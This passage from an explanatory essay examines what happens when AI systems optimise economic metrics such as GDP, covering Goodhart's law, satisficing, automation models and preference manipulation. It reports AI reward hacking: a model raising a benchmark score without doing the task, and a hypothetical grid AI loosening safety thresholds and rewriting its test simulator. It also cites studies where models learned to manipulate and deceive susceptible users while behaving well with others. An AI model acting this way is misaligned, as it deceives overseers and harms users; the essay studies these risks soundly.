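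All this is very different from running an economy. METR's tasks are software work that a program can score. A country gets a new GDP figure every three months, statisticians revise it for years, and millions of people's decisions affect it. An AI can't try a thousand versions of a tax reform on a real country to see which scores best. It might test them in a simulation, but the results would only be as reliable as the simulation.

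A less obvious difference is that GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a score without doing the work, whereas the GDP scenario needs an AI that does the work. If a government rewarded an AI for the published GDP figure, the AI might find it easiest to falsify the statistics, as Chinese provincial officials did on a modest scale. The country would then have worthless accounts and probably some bad policies, but the AI would not have needed to reorganise society to raise output. Competition makes faking harder to sustain, because a company with imaginary revenue eventually fails to pay its suppliers. METR's findings therefore support a narrower claim, that when a capable model can raise its score without doing the intended task, it sometimes does so, even where the rules forbid it.

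### Would more indicators help?

Adding some of what GDP leaves out may not solve the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and a fixed amount of attention limits the total of the four. The researchers tried each possible pair as the system's goal, and in every case users eventually ended up worse off than at the start. This was a calculation within their model, not a study of a real platform, but it shows that two indicators can fail just as one can if people care about four things.

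How the indicators are combined matters as much as how many there are. Suppose the government in the example adds unpriced goods to the score and sets it at 2m + n. The AI gets 150 points for an equal division and 199 for m = 99 and n = 1, so it behaves as before. The fixed weight lets it make up for any loss of n with a smaller gain in m. If the score is instead the lower of m and n, the AI has to raise both, and it ends at 50 and 50.

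*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes a set of measures based on this principle, called Flourishing Metrics. They cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and combine surveys with administrative and behavioural data. A related measure, Return on Flourishing, compares how much a policy or an AI system improves well-being, relative to what would have happened without it, with its costs and risks. Safeguards are meant to stop a gain in one dimension from hiding a serious loss in another, or a gain for one group from hiding another group's loss.

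Ruan and colleagues haven't calibrated the weights or run a field trial, and they don't offer Return on Flourishing as a ready-made goal for an AI to maximise. Such a goal would bring back Christiano's problem. He contrasts improving people's reported life satisfaction with helping them live good lives, and a powerful optimiser could raise reported satisfaction by changing what people say.

The measures look more useful as a warning than as a target. Ruan and colleagues suggest that a fall in flourishing could be an early sign that a system was going wrong. An indicator is more trustworthy as a warning if nobody gains by moving it. A government can also compare several indicators and investigate if output, sleep and friendships move in different directions. Majka and El-Mhamdi think that combining metrics might make the result more robust, but they leave that question for future work.

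### Could people keep correcting the goal?

When a system behaves badly, engineers usually change its goal and try again. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) explains why this may not be enough for a very capable system. In its hypothetical example, an AI maintains the software of an electricity grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The AI reduces shutdowns by loosening the thresholds and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass, increasing the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

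The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a goal must contain an impractical amount of information about what people want if a sufficiently capable agent is to pursue it without causing a catastrophe. By "catastrophe" they mean a result well below what an untrained system would achieve, which could be much milder than extinction. Their assumptions are also strong. In the main theorem, knowing that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other outcome, whereas a person who objects to one dangerous blackout presumably objects to similar ones. A second theorem relaxes this assumption, but only in a stylised way.

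Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are more optimistic about regular correction, as long as people can revise the goal often enough. In the example, suppose people review the economy when it has reached 80 units of m and 20 of n. An extra unit of n is now worth four times as much to them as an extra unit of m, so they tell the AI to maximise n for a while. If it shifts 10 units from m to n before the next review, welfare rises from 7.38 to 7.65. After two more reviews the economy is at 50 and 50, and they can tell the AI to stop. But if it shifts 75 units before anybody looks, the economy ends up at 5 and 95, and welfare falls to 6.16.

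The guarantee therefore depends on speed. It also requires that people know which things matter most to them at that moment, and that the AI doesn't waste resources while shifting them or obstruct the next change of goal. Without the rule against waste, an AI might destroy a great deal of n for a tiny gain in m, and the only safe choice in the model is to switch it off immediately.

They also consider an AI that has to leave everything outside its goal as it found it. If m and n both started at 20, it would raise m to 80 and stop, because it couldn't change n. Combined with regular correction, this restriction leads to the best outcome in the model. Laws that protect rest days or national parks work in a similar way. But in a real economy, almost every large project affects something outside its goal, and nobody has a complete list of what to protect.

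All this applies to the single-maximiser version. In the competitive version, the nearest equivalent is a parliament changing taxes and regulations, which alters what is profitable for firms. But a parliament does this only every few years and only within its own borders.

### Goals with a limit

One could also tell the AI to stop once it has enough, an approach the economist Herbert Simon named *satisficing* in 1956. If the AI in the example only has to bring m to 60, it can use just the idle resources and leave n unchanged.

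The target has to be within reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) simulated a learning program that chooses between uncertain options. When the target was too high, every option kept falling short and the program never settled on one. In a society with 100 units of resources, an AI with a target of 120 market goods would behave much like a maximiser. Growth targets have a related flaw. From 80 and 20, even growth of 3 per cent a year takes welfare below its starting level in the seventh year if nothing improves productivity.

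A satisficer may also do too much to make sure it succeeds. If its task is to keep output above a certain level for ever, more power stations, more stockpiles and more control over the legislature would all make success slightly more likely. A cautious satisficer with enough power might then behave much like a maximiser.

*Quantilisation*, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the search itself. The AI ranks the kinds of things people would ordinarily do by the metric, then picks at random from, for example, the top tenth instead of taking the highest-scoring option. In the earlier example, a ministry has 1,000 projects, and the one with the highest output harms people. If the ministry picks at random from the top 100, it does about 9.3 points of good on average, out of a possible 10, and has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing the harmful project.

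A 1 in 100 risk of making the mistake is small for a single decision, but over 100 independent decisions the chance of making it at least once is 63 per cent. The ministry is still much better off if the harm is temporary, but if the project is one that nobody can undo, quantilisation has only delayed it.

How narrowly one can safely select top scorers on a metric depends on the kind of errors it makes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough rule for metrics in which extreme errors are fairly common. If the correlation between the metric and the goal is 0.9, selection should be no narrower than the top 49 per cent. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

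Jones and Klenow found a correlation of 0.98 between GDP and welfare, for which the same rule gives about 20 per cent. If the errors followed a bell curve instead, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula would allow selecting the best of roughly 185,000 options. The correlation is across countries, so neither figure applies directly to policy. But the gap between them shows that one can infer very little from a correlation of 0.98 about how hard one can safely optimise the metric.

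Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They consider an agent that is penalised for moving away from harmless default behaviour. Even when the metric contains very little information about what people want, some metric and some amount of optimisation will do better than the default. They call this Goldilocks' Law. They prove that a right amount of optimisation exists but don't show how a government could find it.

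All of these limits reduce output, and the loss matters most under competition. In the ministry example, picking from the top 100 projects yields about 9.5 points of output on average, compared with 11 for the maximiser.

### The post-growth proposals of 2026

O'Neill and colleagues want to build limits into the whole economy. They draw on *post-growth* economics, which opposes pursuing GDP growth in wealthy countries. In their version of satisficing, an economy has to meet several thresholds at once, and a surplus on one can't make up for a shortfall on another. If the thresholds in the example were 30 units of m and 30 of n, the AI could stop anywhere between 30 and 70 on either, and welfare would be at least 6.80.

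Their thresholds come from the Doughnut, a framework by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring represents what people need, such as health, education and political voice, and its outer ring represents limits on environmental damage. An economy is in the safe space if it meets the needs without exceeding the limits. Billions of people currently can't meet essential needs, and O'Neill and colleagues count seven of nine environmental boundaries as already crossed. They cite studies suggesting that an economy could meet the needs and stay within the limits. If those studies are wrong, an AI with this goal would have an unreachable target.

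They argue that an AI tasked with getting humanity into the Doughnut is less likely to become a paperclip maximiser than one tasked with maximising GDP. That seems right as a comparison, because the Doughnut covers more of what people care about and includes a stopping point. But their main support is that a bad outcome is harder to imagine, and they offer no model or experiment. An AI could also game the Doughnut's indicators or pursue them too zealously, and free time and family life could still suffer if no indicator covered them well.

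Resource caps are perhaps the most practical part of the programme. O'Neill and colleagues suggest limiting the energy that data centres use and the computing power available to AI. A cap can work even if the AI's goal remains wrong. If the law allows no more than 60 of 100 units of resources for market goods, an AI that maximises m stops at 60 and cannot use the other 40. Nobody has to describe everything that people might do with those 40 units. But the authorities have to enforce the cap against companies that would profit from relaxing it.

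A cap in one country would also push data centres into others. O'Neill and colleagues propose governing AI as a global commons and turning the leading laboratories into collectively owned non-profits. They also see a strong case for developing the technology in a joint institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. A remedy for the competitive version has to bind rivals jointly, and these proposals would do so, but every country that joined would have to trust the others to keep their word.

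## Would an economy run for maximum output still need people as consumers?

An economy can reach maximum output while people buy very little, because a machine that a company buys adds to GDP just as a loaf that a family buys does. In most countries today, household spending is the largest part of GDP, so an economy run for growth would have to keep households rich enough to buy what companies sell. But this depends on facts about workers and machines that AI could change.

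### Maximum output and maximum consumption

The Solow growth model, which the economist Robert Solow published in 1956, makes the difference easy to see. A country produces its output with workers and machines. Every year it saves a fraction *s* of output, the saving rate, and invests it in new machines, while people consume the rest. A fixed fraction δ of the machines wears out. Suppose the number of workers stays the same and capital has a share of one third, so that 1 per cent more machines raises output by a third of 1 per cent. With suitable units, output Y then depends on the stock of machines K like this:

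Y = K^(1/3)

The stock stops growing when the new machines only just replace the ones that wear out, which happens when sY = δK. Substituting K = sY/δ into the first equation gives long-run output:

Y = √(s/δ)

Output therefore rises with the square root of the saving rate, s, and consumption is (1 − s) times output. In the table, output is scaled to equal 100 at a saving rate of one third.

| Saving rate | Long-run output | Consumption |
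|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 77 | 62 |
| 1/3 | 100 | 67 |
| 1/2 | 122 | 61 |
| 7/10 | 145 | 43 |
| 9/10 | 164 | 16 |
| 1 | 173 | 0 |

People consume most when their country saves a third of its output. Raising the saving rate from a third to nine tenths increases output by 64 per cent but cuts consumption by 75 per cent. No country has come close to saving nine tenths of its output. China has invested roughly two fifths of its GDP for most of the past twenty years, which is exceptionally high.

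At a saving rate of nine tenths, the country builds 148 units of machines a year. They all count towards GDP, although they only replace machines that have worn out. A government could correct this by targeting net product, which is GDP minus depreciation. In the long run of this model, net product equals consumption, so both are highest at a saving rate of one third. The correction works because each extra machine adds less output than the one before, until an extra machine adds less than it takes to replace it.

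A GDP maximiser in this economy still has a reason to feed its workers. Long-run output is proportional to the number of workers, and saving all output instead of nine tenths of it raises long-run output by only about 5 per cent. If the resulting hunger removed more than about one worker in twenty, output would fall. As with health and schooling in the earlier example, this doesn't protect anyone who can't work.

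### When machines do all the work

Now suppose machines can do every job, including building more machines. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much, and output is

Y = A × K

where A is what one unit of machines produces in a year. The economy grows at a rate of sA − δ. If A is 0.3 and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year, a saving rate of one third gives growth of 5 per cent, and a saving rate of nine tenths gives 22 per cent.

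Both economies in the next table start with an output of 100, and growth compounds continuously.

| Year | Consumption, saving 1/3 | Consumption, saving 9/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 10 |
| 5 | 86 | 30 |
| 11 | 116 | 112 |
| 20 | 181 | 814 |
| 30 | 299 | 7,351 |

People in the high-saving economy consume much less than the others for the first few years. They overtake them after about 11 years, and after 20 they consume more than four times as much. So in a fully automated economy, a very high saving rate could eventually make people very rich, as long as they receive the tenth of output that isn't saved.

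Nothing in the model ensures that most people remain consumers. When machines can do everything, a person can earn no more than it costs to have a machine do the same work, and that may not pay for food. The tenth of output that isn't saved goes to whoever owns the machines or has a claim on the state. All 7,351 units of consumption could go to a few thousand owners. A strict maximiser would save that tenth too, because saving everything raises growth from 22 to 25 per cent. Switching the target to net product would no longer prevent this, since every extra machine now produces much more than is needed to replace it.

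An economy that can do without people is a long way off, if it ever comes. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth speeds up only once the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that limit overall output, have been automated. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, for example, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. As long as a few such jobs remain, they limit what the rest of the economy can produce, so it is worth supporting the people who do them. Energy and minerals would probably run short too, because growth of 22 per cent a year multiplies output more than 700 times in thirty years. Each extra machine would then add less output than the last, as in the Solow model, but there would be no workers to support.

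The model also has only one kind of good. With several kinds, the invention of a valuable new good can lower measured GDP growth. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by how much people spend on it. Suppose AI makes possible a new treatment that adds years to people's lives, and people soon spend 98 per cent of their money on it. The supply of treatments doesn't grow, while the quantity of everything else doubles every year and its price halves, so its share of spending stays at 2 per cent. Measured growth is then 2 per cent a year, whereas it would be 100 per cent if nobody had invented the treatment.

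Everybody is better off with the treatment, but an AI rewarded for the growth rate would earn more reward by keeping it off the market. The example is extreme, and new goods can also raise measured growth if their own production grows quickly. Still, it shows that even an AI that left people plenty to consume might deny them the things they most wanted.

### Robots that sell to robots

In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 blog post, Scott Alexander imagines how a series of sensible business decisions could disconnect an economy from people. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car and drives her child to soccer practice.

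The company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each change raises profits. Then an automated investment fund buys its shares, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between sites. If every company did the same, the economy would still open mines, build railways and grow, but no people would consume what it produced.

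Alexander's smallest example has two companies. One makes mining robots from steel, the other uses the robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. In the national accounts, the steel is an input, like the baker's flour, but the robots count as investment.

Suppose the steel company has 100 robots. Each robot mines enough steel in a year to make 0.3 of a new robot, and 5 per cent of the robots wear out each year. The company has 125 robots after one year and more than 900 after ten. GDP grows by 25 per cent a year, and nobody consumes anything. This is the fully automated economy with a saving rate of 1. Critch's production web would be a much larger and more complicated loop of the same type.

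After describing the loop, Alexander argues that it probably wouldn't form. The first companies must have sold things to people, because there was nobody else to sell to. The next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every company ultimately exists to satisfy some human demand. Similarly, a fund may own a company and another fund may own that fund, but there should be human shareholders at the end of the chain. A rich person could pay for a closed loop of robots and steel, but it's hard to see why anyone would want to.

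He allows that a company could end up serving nobody by accident. This might happen to a mine if a hundred layers of companies separate it from any human customer and each layer wants something slightly different from what the layer below wants. If each layer passed on 99 per cent of its customers' wishes, for example, only 37 per cent would survive a hundred layers. He cites a real plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could profit from the time light takes to cross the Atlantic, and he isn't sure whose needs that serves.

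The historical argument explains why companies came into existence, not what keeps them going. A company stays in business as long as somebody pays it, whether the customer is a person or another business. The argument about ownership is stronger. As long as people are the shareholders and can take money out, they can buy things, and somebody will want to sell to them.

Alexander also considers companies or charities with goals of their own, such as an automated foundation that pays for mathematics research. He thinks they would matter little, because an entity with 0.1 per cent of the money could direct only about 0.1 per cent of the economy. But that share could grow. Suppose that in the fully automated economy one fund owns 0.1 per cent of the machines and reinvests everything, so its holdings grow by 25 per cent a year. People own the rest and reinvest a third of their income, so their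 holdings grow by 5 per cent a year. The fund would own half of the economy after about 35 years. People earning such returns might well save more than a third, which would slow the growth of the fund's share, but they could stop it only by consuming nothing.

Others have argued in online forums that nobody has a good reason to automate consumption, because consumption is the purpose of all other economic activity. When part of an economy serves only itself, it tends to collapse, and people then call it a bubble. This argument is partly right. A bubble bursts when investors discover that the customers they were counting on aren't coming, and human investors in a loop that made only robots and steel would eventually want money they could spend. Many small loops would therefore probably fail before they could join into a big one. But owners who only wanted more robots would not be disappointed,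 because the loop would keep producing them.

The usual reply is that AI systems could have demands of their own. If everybody stopped buying films and cars and spent the money on rockets, the economy would build rockets rather than collapse. In the same way, AI systems with money could spend it on curing cancer or on an enormous paperclip factory, and companies would make money by supplying them.

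Some economists would object that this isn't final demand unless somebody wants the rocket for its own sake, and that spending in the hope of a profit has to pay off eventually. This is largely a matter of accounting. An accountant for a slave plantation might treat the slaves' food as an input, like fuel for a tractor. If the workers are freed and buy the same food with wages, it counts as household consumption and GDP rises, although nobody has grown any more food. Whether an AI's projects counted as final output would likewise depend on how statisticians classified them, and would make little difference to people who had no share in the output.

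### Can lost wages shrink the economy?

The growth models assume that somebody invests whatever people don't consume. In real economies, this sometimes doesn't happen. In a recession, households spend less, companies see no reason to build new factories, and the old ones stand half idle. If AI took people's wages away, the economy might therefore shrink long before it could turn into a network of robots.

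*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms that know this will happen and automate anyway. Several identical firms sell to the same customers, who include their workers. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves money. The worker then has less to spend, but other firms lose most of those sales.

The lost spending for each automated task is

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the wage, λ is the fraction of income that workers spend on these firms' products, and η is the fraction of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace. With N firms, each firm loses only ℓ/N of sales for every task it automates. Each further task is also harder to hand over to AI than the last, at a rate that depends on a number k. A firm that maximises its profit automates this fraction of its tasks:

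(saving per task − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss, so the best fraction would be (saving per task − ℓ) / k.

In one of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's examples, scaled to a wage of 100, AI does a task for 30, which saves 70. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and new jobs or benefits replace 30 per cent of lost wages, so each automated task reduces the firms' combined sales by 35 (ℓ). There are seven firms, so each loses 5 in sales for every task it automates. The value of k is 100.

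| | No automation | Best for the firms jointly | What each firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Change in profit per task | 0 | +6.1 | +1.6 |
| Workers' income per task | 100 | 75.5 | 54.5 |

Firms and workers would both be better off if automation stopped at 35 per cent. But a firm that held back would still lose sales whenever its rivals automated, and it would have no savings from automation to make up for them. An agreement to stop there wouldn't last, because every firm would gain by breaking it. Better AI makes the problem worse, because if it produces more per task, each firm also automates in the hope of winning customers from its rivals. Since they all do this, no firm gains customers.

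A tax of 30 on each automated task would bring the firms back to 35 per cent. A universal basic income would give people something to live on, but it wouldn't have this effect. Everyone would receive the same amount whether or not they lost their jobs, so a firm would gain just as much by automating one more task.

This is a good explanation of why companies might knowingly destroy their own market, but it is weaker evidence that the economy would produce less. In the basic model, a task yields one unit of output whether a person or an AI does it, so total output stays the same. The lost wages reduce prices and revenue. Inflation-adjusted GDP would not change, so an AI maximising it would detect no problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that if AI also produces more per task, lower prices mean that each dollar buys more.

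The result also depends on how owners use their profits. In the basic model, they spend nothing on the firms' products. If they spent half of their profits on them, the paper's formula implies that firms would automate 61 per cent of tasks instead of 65. The model covers only one industry, and money that owners spend elsewhere would support jobs in other industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that including the rest of the economy would make things worse, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all of them. Which effect is bigger depends on how quickly owners spend or invest their gains. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also say that layoffs on the necessary scale haven't happened yet, and that they have identified a weakness in the economy rather than a crisis under way.

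*Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, which first appeared in 2015, reaches a bleaker conclusion over a longer period. In its model, smart machines can, under certain conditions, leave people unable to buy what the machines produce. In that case, more supply gradually leads to less demand, and in the long run everyone is worse off. In a later version, Benzell and Kotlikoff write that the machines "undermine their customer base".

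The model's important feature is that people grow old. Kotlikoff explains in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* that it is a life-cycle model in which software benefits current generations at the expense of later ones, who can then afford less of what software supplies. A much simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Young people earn 60 and save half, which buys 30 units of machines for the next generation to work with. New software then halves young people's wages. The extra profits go to the old, who own the software and spend the money because they have no later years to save for. The young now save 15, so the next generation starts with half as many machines.

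People in this example end up poor because the economy invests too little. Fixing this would take more saving, which an output maximiser would impose. Benzell and colleagues instead favour carefully designed redistribution, which the later version of their paper describes as specific to people's skills and generation.

Wages don't always fall, either, when automation reduces the labour share, which is the part of national income that people receive for their work. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, wages are highest at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If the labour share starts above that level, automation can lower the share and raise wages at the same time, because output grows faster than the share falls.

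In a textbook production function, for example, a worker with 20 units of capital earns a wage of 2.0 when the labour share is 60 per cent and 2.5 when it is a third. The wage falls to 1.5 at a share of 10 per cent and to 0.2 at 1 per cent. Pay can therefore rise for quite a while as the labour share falls, but not all the way to zero.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues that workers would do much better if AI were far better than people at the jobs it took over, rather than only slightly better, because prices would then fall much further. Someone whose pay halves while prices drop by four fifths can buy two and a half times as much. The argument doesn't assume that AI replaces all human labour, and it would fail if AI did, because someone with no income can't buy anything that isn't free.

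### "Ghost GDP"

In February 2026, stock market investors briefly feared an economy without customers. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which its founder James Van Geelen wrote with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. The essay's opening, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, presents it as a memo from June 2028 and calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

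In the scenario, AI agents replace large numbers of office workers and consumer spending collapses, but GDP and profits keep rising. The essay calls this "ghost GDP", which *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026), a rebuttal on Substack, explains as output that appears in the national accounts but doesn't circulate through the people who used to earn it. IBM's shares fell about 13 per cent on the Monday after the essay came out. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

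Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied that the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

The scenario is difficult because GDP can't keep rising without buyers, so somebody would have to replace the households. In an economy like the American one, households buy 68 per cent of output, companies invest 18 per cent, the government buys 17 per cent and net exports are minus 3 per cent. If household spending fell by a tenth, investment would have to rise by 38 per cent to keep GDP the same. Unsold goods count as investment for a while, because statisticians add them to inventories, but companies soon stop making goods they can't sell.

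That somebody could be companies building data centres and power stations, or a government building weapons. So ghost GDP is possible in principle, and it would look very much like the high-saving economies in the tables. It is much less plausible within two years. Companies invest mainly because they expect to sell more, and most of them still sell to households, directly or through other companies. If consumer spending suddenly collapsed, investment would more probably fall too, and GDP would fall as in an ordinary recession.

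### What would a maximiser do about falling demand?

If spending collapsed, a government could cut interest rates, cut taxes or send people money. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf model an economy in which companies can choose between workers and machines for some tasks. They conclude that policies like these may determine whether the spread of AI leads to a boom or a slump. A competent authority can therefore often prevent a recession, and an AI in charge of GDP would have a strong reason to do so.

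This would not oblige the AI to look after people, because giving money to households is only one way to fill a gap in spending. Suppose spending is 10 units too low and factories are idle. The AI could give 10 units to households, who would buy bread and clothes, or it could order 10 units of machines. Either choice raises this year's GDP by 10. In the fully automated economy, the machines also add 3 units to output the following year, while the bread and clothes add nothing. An AI maximising only the current quarter's GDP would have no reason to prefer either option, but one maximising GDP over a longer period would order the machines.

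An AI maximising GDP would direct spending to households only if there were nothing useful to build, or if building took too long. Building could well be too slow in the early years, when there are too few chip factories or electricians to build data centres any faster. Cheques for everyone might then look like proof that the AI valued its citizens, but they would stop when the construction industry caught up.

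In the competitive version, no single company can make up for the lost consumer spending. The firms in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model all want customers with money, but each would rather the others paid the wages. This gives company owners a selfish reason to support a tax or a basic income, and governments that depend on votes have an even better one. These incentives are probably the best protection people have against a sudden collapse, but they weaken as companies sell more to each other, since a mining company that supplies robot factories doesn't lose orders when families stop going on holiday.

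### Who stays a customer?

A fully automated economy would lose surprisingly little output by keeping people alive and comfortable. Suppose output starts at 100 and people receive a fixed 10 units a year for ever, while everything else goes into machines. Output eventually settles at about 12 per cent below what it would have been if people had received nothing, however large the economy becomes. After thirty years, those 10 units are less than a ten-thousandth of output.

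An AI with almost any other goal, or one that cared even a little about people, would readily accept this trade. A strict maximiser would still refuse, because 12 per cent of a huge economy is a huge amount. It is therefore the clearest case in which people drop out of the economy altogether. It would feed the people whose work it needed until automation was complete, and then feed nobody unless its goal contained a limit or a rule that reserved something for people.

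In the competitive version, people's position depends largely on what they own and whether they can vote. A family that owns some of the machines can live on the income indefinitely. With the numbers used above, each unit of machines produces 0.3 units a year, of which 0.05 goes to replacement, so the family can spend 0.25 without its stake shrinking. If it spends all of that while everyone else reinvests everything, its share of the economy halves about every three years. The family stays comfortable but has less and less command over resources and decisions, which is called relative disempowerment.

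A family that owns nothing and has no job depends on the state. If the state stops paying, the family may be unable to get food or housing, even in an immensely rich country. This would be absolute disempowerment. Alexander suggests that governments and charities could give every citizen a few shares in the automated economy. He thinks this would be a really good outcome, at least temporarily, but that in the long run it would leave people trying to regulate companies more intelligent than they are.

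Individual companies may still need people even when the economy as a whole doesn't. A steel company can sell to robots, but a streaming service or a restaurant chain can't, so it will compete for whatever money and time households have left. When customers buy less, such a company has a reason to try to get them to buy more, and AI gives it new ways to do that.

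## How could people be shaped into better consumers?

A company whose customers have less to spend can lower its prices or make something better. It can also try to change what they want, so that they buy more. Companies have tried this for as long as they have advertised, but an AI that talks to each customer separately and remembers what worked could do it far more thoroughly.

### Do companies create the wants they satisfy?

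The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in the chapter "The Dependence Effect" of *The Affluent Society*, argued that in rich countries production largely creates the wants it satisfies. He imagines a man whom demons visit every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. If the man had no part in creating the demons, it would make sense to produce the shirts. But if he had bred them himself, and satisfying them only made them more demanding, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons".

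Galbraith argues that production creates wants in two ways. People see a neighbour's new car and want one too, and companies advertise. He calls this the *dependence effect*, because wants come to depend on the production that satisfies them. More production therefore doesn't necessarily make people better off, since their wants may have grown just as fast. He adds that nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food, so a want that only advertising can arouse is probably not very urgent.

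In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Friedrich Hayek (1961) accepted that people learn most of their wants from others, but denied that this makes those wants worthless. He thought people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex. Nobody wanted Jane Austen's novels before there were novels, and schools deliberately teach children to enjoy poetry, so if learned wants were worthless, literature would be worthless too. Hayek also denied that any company can decide what people want, because its rivals advertise too, customers can still choose between them, and friends and neighbours influence people much more by their example than any one seller does.

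Hayek was right that the origin of a want doesn't settle its value. But he conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if producers could deliberately determine what consumers wanted, which he thought they obviously couldn't. In 1961 a company could do little more than show everybody the same advertisement and wait for the sales figures. An AI might come closer to determining what consumers want. Hayek's point about rival sellers still applies in the competitive version of the scenario, but not in the single-maximiser version if one system writes all the recommendations.

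### How an assistant that earns from sales could change somebody

Suppose an online shop gives Anna an AI assistant and rewards it for what she spends. Anna works 40 hours a week and has 60 hours free, which she mostly uses for things that cost nothing, such as walking, playing the guitar with a neighbour and eating at friends' houses.

The assistant begins by learning what Anna responds to. Nobody needs to give it a theory of psychology, because it can word similar suggestions differently on different days and repeat whatever works. It may find that she ignores discounts but often buys what a friend has bought, especially on Sunday evenings.

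The assistant can then create a want. When it recommends things Anna already likes, she spends 10 euros a week. If it instead took four weeks to get her interested in indoor climbing, she would spend only 4 euros a week during that time, but 16 euros a week from then on.

| Total sales after | Serving her existing tastes | Changing her tastes first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 40 | 16 |
| 8 weeks | 80 | 80 |
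| 52 weeks | 520 | 784 |

An assistant would never mention climbing if it maximised only this week's sales, but it would if it maximised sales over a year, even though nobody had told it to change her tastes.

In a 2022 paper on induced preference shifts, Micah Carroll and colleagues made this argument about recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online. A system that optimises over a long period has an incentive to move people's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. In simulations, Carroll's team found that designers could counter this by penalising shifts that went too far beyond what would have happened without the system. In 2024, Carroll and others trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate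 them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a test on typical users could have missed the problem.

Rewarding an AI only for short-term sales doesn't fully prevent it from shaping people into better consumers. If a company tries ten versions of its assistant and keeps the one whose customers spend most over a year, the company is selecting for long-term influence, even if each version was trained only to increase short-term sales.

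Anna's climbing takes up time she used to spend walking. The assistant can keep replacing free activities with paid ones by suggesting a restaurant when a friend proposes dinner at home, or a music course instead of an evening with the neighbour. She may enjoy the new activities more, but as with the childcare swap, GDP counts what she pays and doesn't subtract what she gave up. Some free activities also depend on other people, so if most of Anna's friends start eating out, she loses the dinners at home even if her own tastes haven't changed.

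Eventually Anna runs out of hours. The assistant can then earn more only by raising how much she spends per hour, for example by replacing a film at home with a concert, or by selling her things that take no time to use. Anna would fill her days with consumption because she wanted to, whereas people in Pohl's story do so because the law requires it.

Most of this would increase the shop's sales but might not increase GDP. If Anna buys climbing shoes instead of guitar strings, one company gains roughly what another loses. If she spends money she would have saved, consumption rises, but in an economy at full capacity, less is left for investment. GDP is more likely to rise if she works longer to pay for what she now wants.

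Suppose a worker divides 100 hours between work and free time, and earns one unit of goods for each hour she works. Her welfare is 0.4 ln c + 0.6 ln f, where c is the goods she earns and f is her hours of free time, so she chooses to work 40 hours. If an AI that maximises GDP could switch the weights, giving goods 0.6 and free time 0.4, she would choose to work 60 hours and produce 50% more. The AI would have a strong reason to make this change as long as it still needed her work.

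### What models learn when they compete for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, the model read a product description from Amazon and wrote competing sales pitches. Another model played 20 customers with different biographies, who each chose the pitch they preferred. Training then made the first model more likely to write pitches like the winning one. In one variant, it also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch.

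El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new products, candidates or news articles per task. They used another model, GPT-4o, to flag misrepresentation in the sales pitches and disinformation in the other messages. The table shows the results for the variant that predicted the audience's thoughts.

| Task and model | Wins against the original | Flagged messages before | Flagged messages after |
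|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

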